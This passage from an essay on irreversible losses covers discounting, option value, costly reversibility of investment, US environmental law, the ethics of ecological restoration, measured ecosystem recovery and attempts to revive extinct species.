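Suppose a loss does the same amount of harm every year. At a discount rate *r*, harm *t* years from now has a weight of e^(−*rt*), so the total discounted harm over *T* years is (1 − e^(−*rT*))/*r* times the yearly harm. If the loss never ends, the total is 1/*r* times the yearly harm. A loss that ends after *T* years therefore does a fraction 1 − e^(−*rT*) of the discounted harm of a permanent one.

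For a loss that lasts 100 years, the totals are as follows. The unit is one year of the harm at today's weight.

| Discount rate | Cost of 100-year loss | Cost of permanent loss | First as share of second |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3% | 32 | 33 | 95% |
| 1% | 63 | 100 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 9.5% |
| None, over a million years | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.01% |

Governments often assess public projects using discount rates of around 3 per cent. At such a rate, a guarantee of recovery after a century would reduce the estimated harm from a loss by only 5 per cent, so an economist who uses it has little reason to care whether the loss ends then or never. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future is among the most important things people can do, usually reject discounting welfare merely because it lies in the future. For them, the same guarantee reduces the estimated harm by 99.99 per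 cent. This is why many of them consider even a collapse of civilisation much less bad than extinction, provided that people would eventually recover.

However, the longtermist does not consider the 100-year loss trivial, and puts it at about three times the economist's figure. In the table, the loss is 100 without discounting and 32 at 3 per cent. The longtermist and the economist disagree about its share of a permanent loss mainly because the longtermist thinks a permanent loss is much worse.

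Without discounting, whether a loss counts as permanent also depends on how long the future is assumed to be. If mammal diversity takes 6 million years to recover, the loss lasts for all of a million-year future and is in effect permanent, but it lasts for only 0.6 per cent of a billion-year future.

The formula assumes that the yearly harm stays the same, which may be wrong for things that money cannot easily replace. As people grow richer and wild places scarcer, each remaining place may become more valuable. If its value grows by 2 per cent a year, a 3 per cent discount rate is effectively 1 per cent. The present value of a 100-year loss is then 63 per cent of that of a permanent loss, instead of 95 per cent. Economists who agree on the discount rate could therefore still disagree about how much a recovery is worth.

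### Discounting money and discounting welfare

Some of this disagreement disappears once people separate money from welfare. There are good reasons to discount money. Someone who invests about £50,000 today at 3 per cent will have £1 million in a century. An extra pound also usually does less for a rich person than for a poor one, so it will do less for later generations if they are richer. Neither reason implies that pain or happiness matters less because it comes later.

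The main argument against discounting welfare is that the date of a harm or benefit does not seem to matter morally. The economist and philosopher Frank Ramsey called the practice "ethically indefensible" in 1928. Even a low rate has extreme results over long periods. At 1 per cent a year, one death today counts for as much as about 22,000 deaths in 1,000 years' time. Few people would accept this if they were deciding whether to dig up a leaking drum of poison they had buried.

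One argument on the other side is that nobody may be left to benefit. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, discounted welfare at 0.1 per cent a year to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. That rate implies about a 9.5 per cent chance of human extinction within a century. Many opponents of discounting can accept this because it adjusts for probability, not time. In *The precipice*, Ord accepts a discount for the risk of catastrophe but rejects one for time alone. The rate should therefore fall if people make the world safer.

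The economist William Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate was too low to match how people actually save and invest. He might add that a democratic government should not be much more patient than its citizens. But people's saving mostly shows how they weigh their own present against their own future. If a man would rather have £100 now than £150 in ten years, it doesn't follow that he may impose a loss on somebody else because the loss is ten years away.

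A more troubling argument for discounting is that without it, the present generation might have to give up almost everything. Suppose a project would improve each of the next million years by a ten-thousandth of one year's total welfare. The gains add up to 100 years' worth, so a simple sum would justify enormous hardship now. The philosopher Derek Parfit answered in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that this shows only that there is a limit to what each generation can be morally required to sacrifice. A person may refuse to ruin their own life for a stranger without thinking that the stranger's welfare counts for less.

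Parfit made a similar reply to those who say that people owe more to their own children than to distant descendants. He accepted that this may be true, but argued that such duties do not shrink by a fixed percentage each year and may never shrink to nothing, especially the duty not to cause serious harm. Together, these replies make it hard to defend a constant 3 per cent discount on welfare over several centuries, though they do less to settle how much any generation has to sacrifice.

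### People who die before the recovery

One objection to calling a loss reversible when recovery takes generations is that the recovery mostly benefits people who did not bear the loss. Calling such a loss reversible, on this view, treats humanity as one long-lived person who suffers first and benefits later. The couple who lost their savings at thirty-five got their own money back. But if a woman develops skin cancer in 2030 because of ozone that manufacturers destroyed before she was born, a recovery of the ozone layer in 2066 will benefit other people. The IPCC made a related point in its third assessment report, noting that problems of fairness between generations arise for every process that takes longer than a human generation.

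The objection is right that recovery is not compensation, and the formula does not treat it as compensation. It counts all 100 years of harm from a 100-year loss. Recovery stops further harm but subtracts nothing from the harm already done. The formula does not account for who bears the harm, so anyone who uses it has to consider fairness separately.

It also helps to say for whom a loss is irreversible, as Pols and Romijn do. The damage to the ozone layer may be irreversible for a woman born in 1950 and reversible for her great-grandchildren. Both descriptions can be true, but a government that describes the damage only as reversible leaves out the people who are worst off.

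The objection also does not show that a slow recovery is no better than none. A loss that lasts a century leaves about four generations uncompensated, while a permanent loss leaves every later generation uncompensated. Someone who cares about uncompensated victims should therefore care a great deal about whether the loss ends. The exception is someone who thinks that imposing an uncompensated loss is equally wrong however many people suffer it. That person would forbid both losses and see little difference between them.

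There are sometimes other ways to compensate people who live through the wait. A government could pay for sunscreen, skin checks and cancer treatment while the ozone layer recovers, or for sea walls while the climate stays warm. Such help has to arrive within the victims' lifetimes, so someone has to notice the loss by then, and whoever is responsible must still exist and be able to pay. This becomes harder the longer the wait. A company that has run a system for sixty years might correct the system's objective and fully repair the loss only after most of the people who went without have died.

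## The view that the cost of reversal is what matters

Economists usually treat irreversibility as a matter of degree and measure it by the cost of going back. On this view, buying a new van is slightly irreversible, because a week later a dealer will pay less for it than the owner did, and building a power station is much more so. Sunstein describes a continuum, on which the question is usually how much people would have to pay to reverse an effect, rather than whether they can.

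Unlike defenders of the strict view, economists deliberately let people's budgets affect whether a loss counts as irreversible. Of the two towns with flooded archives, the poor one could not afford to restore its records, so it had more reason to move them upstairs before the flood. People mostly ask whether a loss is irreversible to decide what to do beforehand, and for that they often need to know the cost of reversal.

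### The forest and the chance to learn

The economic theory began with work on preserving wild places. In *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (1972), Anthony Fisher, John Krutilla and Charles Cicchetti distinguished pollution from the loss of whole environments, such as by clear-cutting a redwood forest or damming the Grand Canyon. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher examined how decisions that could cause such losses should change when decision-makers do not yet know the costs and benefits. They began with the economist Allen Kneese's complaint that studies of pollution damage had treated uncertain effects as certain.

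Suppose an authority must either preserve a virgin redwood forest for recreation or open it to loggers. If it preserves the forest, it can still sell the timber after learning that visitors care little about the forest, but if it logs the forest first, it can't act on later evidence that they cared a great deal. Arrow and Fisher concluded that the authority should reduce its estimate of the benefits of logging to reflect the options it would lose. The French economist Claude Henry reached a similar result in the same year. He called the value of keeping the choice open "option value", while Arrow and Fisher called it "quasi-option value".

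Fisher later set out three conditions for this value to exist, which Sunstein quotes. The costs and benefits must be uncertain, the uncertainty must be likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the alternatives must be irreversible. Delaying the choice does not improve it unless there is a prospect of learning more in the meantime.

### What waiting is worth

An example shows how option value depends on the cost of reversal. A water company is considering whether to put weed-eating fish into a reservoir. The fish would save it £10,000 in the first year. After that, they are equally likely to stay under control and save another £20,000 or to breed too fast and do £40,000 of damage. If they start to breed too fast, the company can remove them at a cost *c* before they do any damage. Instead of adding the fish now, the company could wait a year and learn from a trial in a neighbouring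 reservoir how they behave.

In thousands of pounds, introducing the fish now is worth 10 + 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × min(*c*, 40), or 20 − 0.5 × min(*c*, 40). The formula uses min(*c*, 40), the smaller of *c* and 40, because the company would never pay more than 40 to avoid damage of 40. If the company waits, it gets nothing in the first year and introduces the fish only if the trial goes well, which is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10.

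| Cost of removal (£000) | Value of acting now | Value of waiting | If the company has acted and the fish breed too fast |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 20 | 10 | It removes them |
| 10 | 15 | 10 | It removes them |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | It removes them |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | It removes them |
| 40 | 0 | 10 | Either choice costs the same |
| 400 | 0 | 10 | It puts up with the damage |
| Removal impossible | 0 | 10 | It has to put up with the damage |

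The two choices are equally good when removal costs 20. If removal costs between 20 and 40, the company would be right to remove the fish if they bred too fast, but it would do better not to introduce them yet. So a loss can be well worth reversing and still cost enough to reverse that waiting is justified.

At a removal cost of 30, introducing the fish now is worth 5 on average, waiting is worth 10, and never introducing them is worth nothing. A manager who treated the decision as now or never would wrongly introduce them now, because the manager would compare the 5 only with nothing.

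The probability of a bad outcome matters as much as the cost of reversal. If the probability that the fish breed too fast is *p*, acting now is worth 10 − *p* × min(*c*, 40) more than waiting. The saving of 20 doesn't affect this difference, because the company gets it in the good case whether or not it waits. Ben Bernanke, later chairman of the US Federal Reserve, called this the "bad news principle" in 1983: only the possible bad outcomes affect whether to delay an irreversible investment. If *p* is below one in four, the company should introduce the fish now even if nobody could ever remove them. So irreversibility alone does not justify caution. Sunstein makes the same point with the removal of a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but which few people mind.

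Introducing the fish and removing them if they cause trouble is a small-scale case of the correct-after-noticing strategy. The example favors this strategy because the company notices the problem before any damage occurs. If the company noticed only after half the damage had occurred, it would lose at least 20 in the bad case even if removal were free, and acting now would be no better than waiting.

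### Prohibitive costs and impossible repairs

Once removal costs more than 40, a higher cost does not change what the company should do today. It will live with the damage whether removal would cost £50,000 or £50 million, or is impossible. This is a practical advantage over the strict view, because the company only has to find out whether removal would cost more than the damage. Under the strict view, it would have to find out whether anyone could ever remove the fish, which may be unanswerable.

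A loss that is prohibitively costly to reverse still differs from a strictly irreversible one, because the cost can fall later. Suppose the damage comes to 4 a year for ten years and removal costs 60 at first. After five years, someone develops a bait that kills only this species and would clear the reservoir for 5. By then the fish have done 20 of damage, so the total loss is 25 instead of 40. A company that had considered removal impossible might not have looked for a bait. Prohibitively costly losses, unlike strictly irreversible ones, therefore give people a reason to keep records, store samples and pay for some research.

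A predictable fall in cost may also change what people should do today. Ignoring discounting, a bait expected after five years would make introducing the fish now worth 7.5, still less than 10. A bait expected after two years would limit the bad case to 13 and make acting now worth 13.5, so the company should go ahead. A prohibitive cost therefore calls for the same choice as an impossibility only if nobody expects a cheap enough repair soon enough. Costs can also rise, for instance if the fish escape into a river.

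As with the recommender's community, the answer depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose the fish do £40,000 of damage to the company and £360,000 to anglers and farmers downstream, and removal costs £100,000. The company will consider removal too expensive, although removing the fish would save £300,000 overall. The problem is worse under a proxy objective, because any spending to repair something the objective omits looks wasteful.

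### Selling at a loss

In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same reasoning to companies' ordinary investments. They treated an investment as irreversible when its cost is sunk, meaning that the firm cannot recover the money. Spending on an advertising campaign is irreversible in this sense. Buying office computers is partly irreversible, because they usually resell for much less than they cost, while putting money in a bank account is reversible. A firm that makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to wait for news, and Dixit and Pindyck argued that it should count the value of that chance as part of the investment's cost.

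Early models often assumed that firms could not resell capital at all. Kenneth Arrow called this an "extreme assumption" in 1968. Abel and Eberly's *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty* allows firms to sell capital for less than they paid and includes fixed costs of investing. In their model, a firm buys capital when an extra unit is valuable enough, sells when it is worth little enough, and otherwise does neither.

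In *Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* (1996), Abel and Eberly examined how much the resale price of capital affects investment. They used the user cost, which is the yearly cost of owning a piece of capital. For a £100,000 machine with interest at 5 per cent and wear at 10 per cent a year, the user cost is about £15,000. If a firm could always resell at the purchase price, it would buy another machine whenever one would bring in more than £15,000 a year, and sell one whenever it brought in less.

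When resale means a loss and future demand is uncertain, the firm needs two thresholds. It might buy only if another machine would bring in at least £18,000 a year, and sell only if a machine brought in less than £13,000. Between those figures it keeps the machines it has. If resale were impossible, the threshold for buying would be higher.

Abel and Eberly's calculations suggest that even a small resale loss can move the thresholds considerably. With a small gap between the purchase and resale prices, the user costs were closer to those under complete irreversibility than to those under costless reversal. A firm that can resell its machines at a modest loss should therefore time its purchases more like a firm that can never resell them than like one that can always resell them at full price.

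When an extra machine would barely pay for itself, the firm loses almost nothing by waiting a few more weeks, so even a modest loss on resale can make waiting worthwhile. In standard models, when this loss is small, the distance between the thresholds for buying and selling grows roughly with its cube root, so if the loss shrinks to an eighth, the thresholds are still about half as far apart.

The result concerns when firms should buy and sell. It does not imply that a small resale loss does almost as much harm as having no resale market. In the reservoir example, raising the removal cost from nothing to £1,000 makes acting now worth only £500 less. But the result does suggest that waiting a little longer can be worthwhile even when a decision is cheap to reverse, if useful news arrives all the time and little is lost by waiting.

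Resale losses are common. In *The Macroeconomics of Partial Irreversibility*, Baley and Blanco (2023) say that the gap between purchase and resale prices is significant and differs between industries. They attribute it to fees, taxes, obsolescence, equipment that suits only one kind of business, and sellers who know more than buyers about the equipment's condition. They also use such a gap to represent irreversibility in *The Macroeconomics of Irreversibility* (2024).

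Some evidence also suggests that the gap affects what companies do. Bai, Li and colleagues, in *Does Costly Reversibility Matter for U.S. Public Firms?*, found that investment was positive in 92.75 per cent of their observations, negative in 5.79 per cent and inactive in 1.46 per cent. Growing firms would mostly buy equipment, and most firms would replace worn-out machines, even if resale were free, so this pattern alone is weak evidence. However, Bai and colleagues also found that a standard investment model could match the pattern while explaining the average value premium, the higher return on shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets. They answer the question in their title with "Yes, most likely", which seems about right.

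### Paying for an option

Sunstein (2006) applies option value to public policy in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, which proposes an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, if a harm is irreversible and regulators do not know how large or likely it is, they should buy an "option" to prevent it later. This usually means paying extra to keep the present situation unchanged while they learn more.

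The idea comes from finance, where an option is a right, but not an obligation, to do something later. Sunstein gives the example of an investor who buys land with gold under it even though extracting the gold would cost more than it is worth. If the cost falls, the investor can start mining. Similarly, where divorce is difficult, a couple has more reason to take their time before marrying.

The amount worth paying for the chance to wait depends on the cost of reversal. If nobody could remove the fish, the water company should pay up to £10,000, on top of the first year's savings it gives up. If removal cost £30,000, it should pay up to £5,000, and if removal cost less than £20,000, it should pay nothing. Sunstein likewise says the size of the "irreversibility premium" depends on the details.

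Sunstein's principle would add little without option value. Permanent harms are usually worse than temporary ones, so irreversibility would simply make a harm more serious, and regulators already have reason to prevent serious harms. Option value gives them a separate reason to act before they know whether a harm will be serious. Paying for flexibility can be the right decision even if they later find that they did not need it. Sunstein also has another conception of irreversibility, which concerns losses that differ in kind from money.

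The judge Richard Posner made a similar argument about climate change. He compared modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions to buying an option, because they would make it cheaper to slow or stop warming later if it proved dangerous. Sunstein agrees that this matters but points out that Posner does not use "option" in its technical sense, and that a full analysis would also have to count what the cuts themselves make irreversible.

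### When precaution is irreversible too

Precautions can also have irreversible costs. If a government makes power companies replace their coal plants and warming turns out to be mild, nobody gets the money back. Precautions can create new dangers too. Sunstein gives the example of cutting fossil fuel use and relying more on nuclear energy, which could itself do irreversible harm. A rule that simply forbade irreversible harm might therefore forbid both taking a precaution and failing to take it.

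This difficulty doesn't arise in Arrow and Fisher's forest example because only one of the choices is irreversible. For climate policy, Fisher wrote that it was unclear in the abstract whether uncertainty and irreversibility were reasons to delay spending on emissions cuts or to bring it forward. Some economists have concluded that these are reasons to spend less.

Sunstein replies that the choice depends on how likely and how large the losses are on every side. For climate change, he judges that the irreversible losses from warming justify the irreversible cost of larger emissions cuts. The objection need not defeat his principle, because he asks regulators to pay a premium to avoid irreversible harm, not to avoid it at any price. The company in the reservoir example faces the same kind of choice. If it waits, it never recovers the first year's £10,000, so both options have an irreversible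 cost, and it should wait only when it expects to avoid a larger one.

Measuring irreversibility by cost helps in comparing policies. Someone who knows only that two policies would each cause a strictly irreversible loss has no basis for choosing between them. An economist can compare the value of each loss and, if reversal is possible, the cost of reversing it.

But this reply makes the principle harder to use, because regulators have to estimate probabilities, and Sunstein designed the principle for cases in which they do not know how likely the harm is. A rough judgement is often enough. If nobody could remove the fish, the company would only have to decide whether the chance of trouble was above or below one in four. When experts cannot agree even on that, option value is still a reason for caution, but it does not determine how much to pay.

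### "Irreversible and irretrievable" in US law

US environmental law has long required officials to consider irreversible losses. Under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), signed in 1970, federal agencies must publish a detailed statement before taking major actions that significantly affect the environment. Under the original wording, quoted by the Federal Transit Administration, the statement had to cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" that the action would involve. Congress replaced that part of the act in 2023, according to the notes on CustomsMobile, but the Federal Register (2026) describes the duty in almost the same words.

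Agencies give the two adjectives different meanings. The Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land, calls a decision irreversible if it would destroy or remove a resource, or if useful renewal would take longer than the useful life of the project or come only "at exorbitant expense". This definition combines the strict view with tests of time and cost. Oddly, under the time test, clearing grassland that needs thirty years to recover is irreversible for a project with a useful life of twenty years but not for one with a useful life of fifty.

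The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses "irretrievable" for the loss of production, harvest or use of natural resources. If an airport uses a wheat field as a car park for three summers and then gives it back, the three harvests are irretrievable but the decision is reversible. The distinction also answers the argument that every loss is irreversible because time passes. Jones's afternoon of work and the water company's first year of savings are irretrievable, but Jones can work tomorrow and the company can introduce the fish next year.

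Officials sometimes apply the cost test directly. The Bureau of Land Management's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, part of a draft land-use plan, concludes that letting juniper spread into sagebrush is not irreversible, because treating the juniper could restore the forage. The City of New York's *Irreversible and Irretrievable Commitment of Resources*, written for a zoning change in the Bronx, defines "irreversible" as describing "the loss of future options". This is close to Arrow and Fisher's idea, although the city applies the word mainly to nonrenewable resources, such as minerals.

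Sunstein sees option value as a rationale for the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Preparing an environmental impact statement takes time and money, but it lets officials and the public learn about possible losses while they can still avoid them. Under the act, officials must consider environmental harm, but they may still approve a project that causes it. Courts have insisted that agencies prepare the statement before making irretrievable commitments, since an agency that has already signed contracts has little use for what it learns.

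## The view that a restored thing may not replace what was lost

Measuring irreversibility by the cost of reversing a loss assumes that enough money could bring back the same good, or one just as valuable. Some philosophers deny this because they think a replanted forest or a revived species may be a different good from the one people lost, however closely it resembles the original. On this view, a loss can be irreversible even when the repair is cheap, quick and physically perfect.

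### Goods with no substitute

Sunstein takes his second conception of irreversibility from environmental ethics. He argues that when people call the loss of a species irreversible, they mean that the species was "qualitatively distinctive", a good they do not value on the same scale as money or other goods, and not only that the loss is grave and would take a great deal of compensation. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable. Someone who thought a friendship was equivalent to a sum of money, for example, would misunderstand what a friendship is.

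Such goods still have finite value. People will spend only so much to visit a beach or save a species, and parents take some precautions for their children but not others. Distinctive goods can also be at stake on both sides of a decision, as when a wind farm would help to slow warming but spoil an irreplaceable view. Sunstein therefore draws no particular policy from this conception, whereas option value gives regulators a reason to pay a premium. He thinks option value suits climate change better, and distinctiveness suits extinction.

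The US Supreme Court came close to the same idea in 1987, when it wrote that environmental injury "can seldom be adequately remedied by money damages". Sunstein reads this as implicitly recognizing incommensurability.

A good can be incommensurable with money and still be replaceable. If a storm strips the sand from a beach and the council pumps more ashore, a swimmer who would never have put a price on the old beach may be entirely satisfied with the new one. For the loss to be irreversible, later goods of the same kind must also be inadequate replacements. Sunstein gives an example from the political theorist Robert Goodin, in which people may value a wild river for its origins and history, and an artificial watercourse would not make up for losing it.

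### The forgery argument

The philosopher Robert Elliot made the best-known case for this further claim in *Faking Nature* (1982). He imagined a company that wants to mine coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to rebuild them afterwards. Everyone in the example agrees that the dunes have value apart from their usefulness, but the company says the loss will be temporary. Its argument relies on what Elliot called the restoration thesis, that creating something of equal value later compensates for destroying something valuable now.

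The usual reply is that restoration projects rarely work as promised. Elliot allowed the engineers as much skill as they liked and still rejected the thesis. The blog essay *Robert Elliot Faking Nature* (2016) sets out his argument roughly like this:

1. An original work of art has a value that a forgery lacks, even if the two are identical.
2. A restored landscape is like a forged work of art in the relevant respects.
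3. Therefore, an original landscape has a value that a restored one lacks, even if the two are identical.

Elliot supported the first premise with cases in which an object's past changes its value. In one, a man who was promised a Vermeer for his birthday receives an exact replica of one that no longer exists. In another, the owner of a beautiful sculpture learns that the artist carved it from the bone of someone murdered for the purpose. *Contrefaire l'art ou contrefaire la nature* (Light, 2009) recounts a similar experience Elliot had with a stand of mountain ash. He had long admired the trees, but valued them less once he discovered that people had planted them to replace a forest that had burnt down.

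One objection to the first premise is that two identical things must have the same value. Elliot answered that this begs the question, because the dispute is over whether value depends only on a thing's present properties. He seems right. If a woman loses the watch her grandfather gave her on his deathbed, an identical watch from a shop will hardly make up for it.

A 1986 review of Elliot's article, also titled *Faking Nature*, argues that Elliot showed only that some people value natural areas more than restored ones, not that natural areas are more valuable. This is a serious problem if Elliot wanted to establish a value that everyone ought to recognise. It matters much less to a principal choosing an objective, because the objective should reflect what the principal cares about. Similarly, the woman does not have to prove that her grandfather's watch was objectively better than the new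 one.

The second premise is weaker. The philosopher Richard Sylvan pointed out that forgers deceive people, whereas restorers need not pretend that nobody has touched the land. The 1986 review suggests that restoring a great work, such as the Sistine Chapel ceiling, is a closer comparison, which would not support Elliot's conclusion. Light separates "malicious" restoration, which people offer as an excuse for destroying something, from "benevolent" restoration, which repairs harm already done. He thinks the comparison with forgery applies only to the malicious kind.

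These replies show that "forgery" is the wrong word, but they don't support the mining company's case. The restorers of the Sistine ceiling worked on Michelangelo's own plaster and paint, whereas a company that has dug up a dune has none of the original left to restore. Art restoration is a good comparison for a polluted river that still has its old bed and most of its species. A rebuilt dune is more like an honest copy, such as the replica Vermeer, whose recipient was told it was a replica. Elliot could therefore drop the forgery comparison and argue directly that people value some things for their history, which no copy shares.

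Anyone who values a place for its history has to say which history matters. Elliot valued land that people had not modified, and accepted that this is a matter of degree. But Dartmoor, which promoters often describe as one of England's last wildernesses, was forest until prehistoric farmers cleared it. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott objects that the idea of untouched wilderness leaves out the peoples who had shaped the Americas before Europeans arrived, and that governments have used it to evict Indigenous people from their land. These are good reasons not to value only untouched land, but they don't show that history is irrelevant. A terraced hillside that the same families have farmed for a thousand years has a past that new terraces would lack.

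Even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that the restored land lacks something. Other improvements might outweigh that lack, and Elliot agreed that turning a barren landscape into a richer one may be good.

### Katz's objection to restoring at all

The philosopher Eric Katz goes further. He argues that people make artefacts to serve purposes, whereas natural things have no such function and exist independently. In his view, intervening in a natural system, even to improve it, turns it into an artefact, so a restored forest is a human product that looks like nature. In *The Big Lie* (1992), Katz compared restoration to "putting a piece of furniture over a stain in the carpet". He also considers restoration itself wrong because it expresses a wish to dominate nature.

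Ladkin replies that people can restore land without dominating it if they work with nature, aim at the land's health and diversity, learn from it and consider how it would develop on its own. *On the Ethical Significance of Ecological Restoration* (King 2019) likewise defends restoration as a kind of collaboration. This seems a fair answer to the charge of domination, since engineers who remove a dam and let the river find its own course exercise little control over it. But the dam remains part of the river's history, so the reply does not show that they have restored what Katz thinks was lost.

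Restored places go on changing, which is a difficulty for both Katz and Elliot. Light imagines an old restoration that has become an essential corridor for endangered animals between two protected areas. Most people would object to replacing it with a newer restoration, but they would have no reason to if it were only a fake. Restoration cannot give a place its old history, but the place acquires a new one that people can also come to value. Warsaw's Old Town, which German forces destroyed in the Second World War and Poles rebuilt afterwards, is now a World Heritage Site because of the reconstruction.

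### Quantity, function and history

Degraded restoration covers shortfalls in quantity, function, and identity or history. Suppose a town demolishes a market hall with 50 stalls and later rebuilds it. A new hall with only 30 stalls falls short in quantity, and one with 50 stalls but a leaking roof falls short in function. Even if the new hall has 50 stalls and a sound roof, people whose grandparents built the first one may feel that it isn't the same place.

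The town can measure the first two and reduce them by spending more. Historians can establish whether the hall is the original, but they cannot measure how far a new one falls short of being the old one, and better building work would not bring it closer. If good plans survive, the hall is recoverable on the information criterion, but a hall built from them would still be a different hall.

### What recovering ecosystems lack

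Ecologists have measured shortfalls in quantity and function at damaged sites. *Anthropogenic ecosystem disturbance and the recovery debt* (Moreno-Mateos, Barbier and colleagues, 2017) combined 348 studies of 3,035 plots recovering from logging, mining, farming, oil spills and other disturbances. Each study compared a recovering site with its earlier state or with an undisturbed site nearby.

Researchers have measured the "recovery debt", the shortfall that builds up while an ecosystem recovers. Suppose a wetland normally holds 100 pairs of birds. It holds 20 when pollution stops, and the number rises steadily to 80 over the next 20 years. The wetland has averaged 50 pairs below normal, so its yearly debt is 50 per cent. On a graph, the total debt is the area between the normal level and the recovery curve, and dividing it by the number of years gives the yearly figure. If the wetland later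 returns to 100 pairs, the total debt stops growing but does not shrink.

| Measure | Yearly deficit (95% confidence interval) | Average years since recovery began |
|---|---:|---:|
| Abundance of organisms | 46–51% | 22 |
| Species diversity | 27–33% | 16 |
| Carbon cycling | 32–42% | 24 |
| Nitrogen cycling | 31–41% | 14 |

Former mines had the largest deficits in diversity and carbon. Ecosystems hit by hurricanes, which the researchers included for comparison, had the smallest deficits in every measure except abundance.

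In more than a third of the 3,816 comparisons behind the table, the measured quantity started above its normal level, as nitrogen does in a polluted lake, and Moreno-Mateos and colleagues counted the excess as a deficit. An abundance debt of about half therefore does not necessarily mean that a typical recovering site has half its usual plants and animals. A recovery debt also does not show that recovery will remain incomplete, because a slowly reversible loss produces one too.

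A better test for lasting shortfalls is whether older recoveries are more complete than younger ones. *Restoration and repair of Earth's damaged ecosystems* (Jones, Jones and colleagues, 2018) found that older recoveries were no more complete. Across 400 studies, ecosystems typically improved by about 3 per cent a year but rarely recovered fully. This is not independent confirmation, because the two teams shared several members and both started from 972 articles found in searches up to May 2013. Half the data also covered no more than ten years of recovery, so some of these ecosystems may need more time.

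Jones and colleagues also found that actively restored sites recovered no faster or more fully than sites left alone once the damage ended. If that is right, most of the benefit of correcting a harmful policy comes from stopping the harm. But only 16 of the studies compared the two approaches directly, and people may choose to restore the sites least likely to recover unaided.

*Terrestrial ecosystem restoration increases biodiversity and reduces its variability* (Atkinson, Brudvig and colleagues, 2022) analysed 83 studies on land, found through a separate literature search. Restored sites had 20 per cent more biodiversity than degraded ones but 13 per cent less than undamaged ones, and the gap with undamaged sites did not close with age. Half the restorations were less than about seven years old, though the oldest was over fifty.

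Other findings are more hopeful. In *Rapid Recovery of Damaged Ecosystems* (2009), Jones and Schmitz reviewed 240 studies and concluded that recovery can be much faster than the centuries or millennia some had predicted. *A Global Review of Salt Marsh Restoration* (2026) found that most single methods, such as letting the tide back in, brought marshes reasonably close to natural ones, though planting did not.

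Whether a recovery looks complete also depends on what researchers count, because a forest can have as many species as before without having the same ones. Metz, Farwig and colleagues (2026), in *Biodiversity resilience in a tropical rainforest*, surveyed 62 plots in Ecuador, ranging from working pasture and cacao plantations to old-growth forest. Within 30 years, regrowing forest regained more than 90 per cent of its former abundance and diversity, but its mix of species was only about 75 per cent similar to that of old growth.

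Metz and colleagues estimated that the median time for the mix of species to reach 90 per cent of the old-growth level was about 52 years on former cacao land and 77 on former pasture. For the insects and other arthropods in the leaf litter on former cacao land, it was over 700 years. They fitted a curve that assumes each group will eventually approach its old-growth level, so these figures estimate how long recovery would take if it happens. Forest still covered about three-quarters of the surrounding landscape, which probably helped recovery.

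The return of plants and animals does not guarantee that an ecosystem works as it did. *Hydromorphological Restoration of Streams Does Not Ensure the Recovery of Ecosystem Functioning* (Haase, Allen and colleagues, 2026) combined 66 studies of nine stream functions, such as the breakdown of dead leaves. Restored streams still removed nitrate more slowly than undamaged ones, and no function moved detectably closer to its undamaged level with time. However, only one function had clearly differed between degraded and undamaged streams, so the results are weak evidence of lasting damage. That function, oxygen production by photosynthesis, was higher in the degraded streams, so an increase in a function can be a sign of damage rather than improvement.

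Restoration that improves one measure can also neglect another. *Restoration Contexts and Trends in the Brazilian Atlantic Forest* (2026) reports that tree plantations stored carbon faster than other kinds of restoration but often did less for biodiversity. An owner who noticed that a forest was gone and added only carbon to a system's objective would repeat the original mistake, because the objective would still omit biodiversity.

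### Revived species

Biologists have tried to bring back some extinct species, and these attempts are a good test of how much identity matters. In 2016, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the main global list of threatened species, published guidance on them. The IUCN calls the results "proxies", substitutes that represent the extinct species in some respect, such as appearance, behaviour or ecological role. It considers the popular term "de-extinction" misleading because the word implies that a species could return complete in its genes, body and behaviour.

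The closest anyone has come to bringing back an extinct animal was with the Pyrenean ibex, or bucardo, a subspecies of wild goat. Biologists froze skin cells from the last one, a female called Celia, before a falling tree killed her in 2000. They later put the nuclei of these cells into the eggs of domestic goats, and in 2003 a surrogate mother carried one clone to term. The kid died of a lung defect within minutes.

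The attempt to bring back the bucardo by cloning produced one animal, whose lungs did not work, and there was no male for it to breed with. Even a healthy clone would have had a domestic goat's mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and no other bucardo to learn from. Since 2014, conservationists have released ibex of a surviving subspecies in the French Pyrenees, and these have bred. The releases are a better recovery than the clone for someone who wants wild goats grazing on those mountains, but not a recovery for someone who wants the bucardo.

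In April 2025 the American company Colossal Biosciences announced that it had brought back the dire wolf, a large predator that died out more than 10,000 years ago. Its scientists had read DNA from an ancient tooth and skull, made 20 edits to the genes of grey wolf cells, and cloned three pups from those cells. The company estimated that dire wolf and grey wolf DNA is about 99.5 per cent identical, which leaves about 12 million differences in a genome of roughly 2.4 billion letters.

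The IUCN's specialist group on wolves, dogs and foxes responded the same month, saying that the pups were neither dire wolves nor proxies for them under the 2016 guidance. Beth Shapiro, Colossal's chief scientist, had defended the name by arguing that biologists can classify species by appearance. In May she told *New Scientist* that the animals were grey wolves with 20 edits and that nobody could bring back an identical copy of an extinct species. Colossal continued to call them dire wolves. In October 2025 the IUCN's members adopted a policy that neither endorses nor rules out synthetic biology in conservation and calls for case-by-case decisions.

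Shapiro and the specialists largely agreed on what the laboratory had done but disagreed about what makes an animal a dire wolf. If appearance were enough, a careful breeder might one day produce one without any ancient DNA. But editing a grey wolf will never produce one if descent is necessary, however many of the 12 million differences the company removes. The bucardo clone had a better claim to be a bucardo, because its nuclear DNA came directly from the last one.

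### What a revised objective can put back

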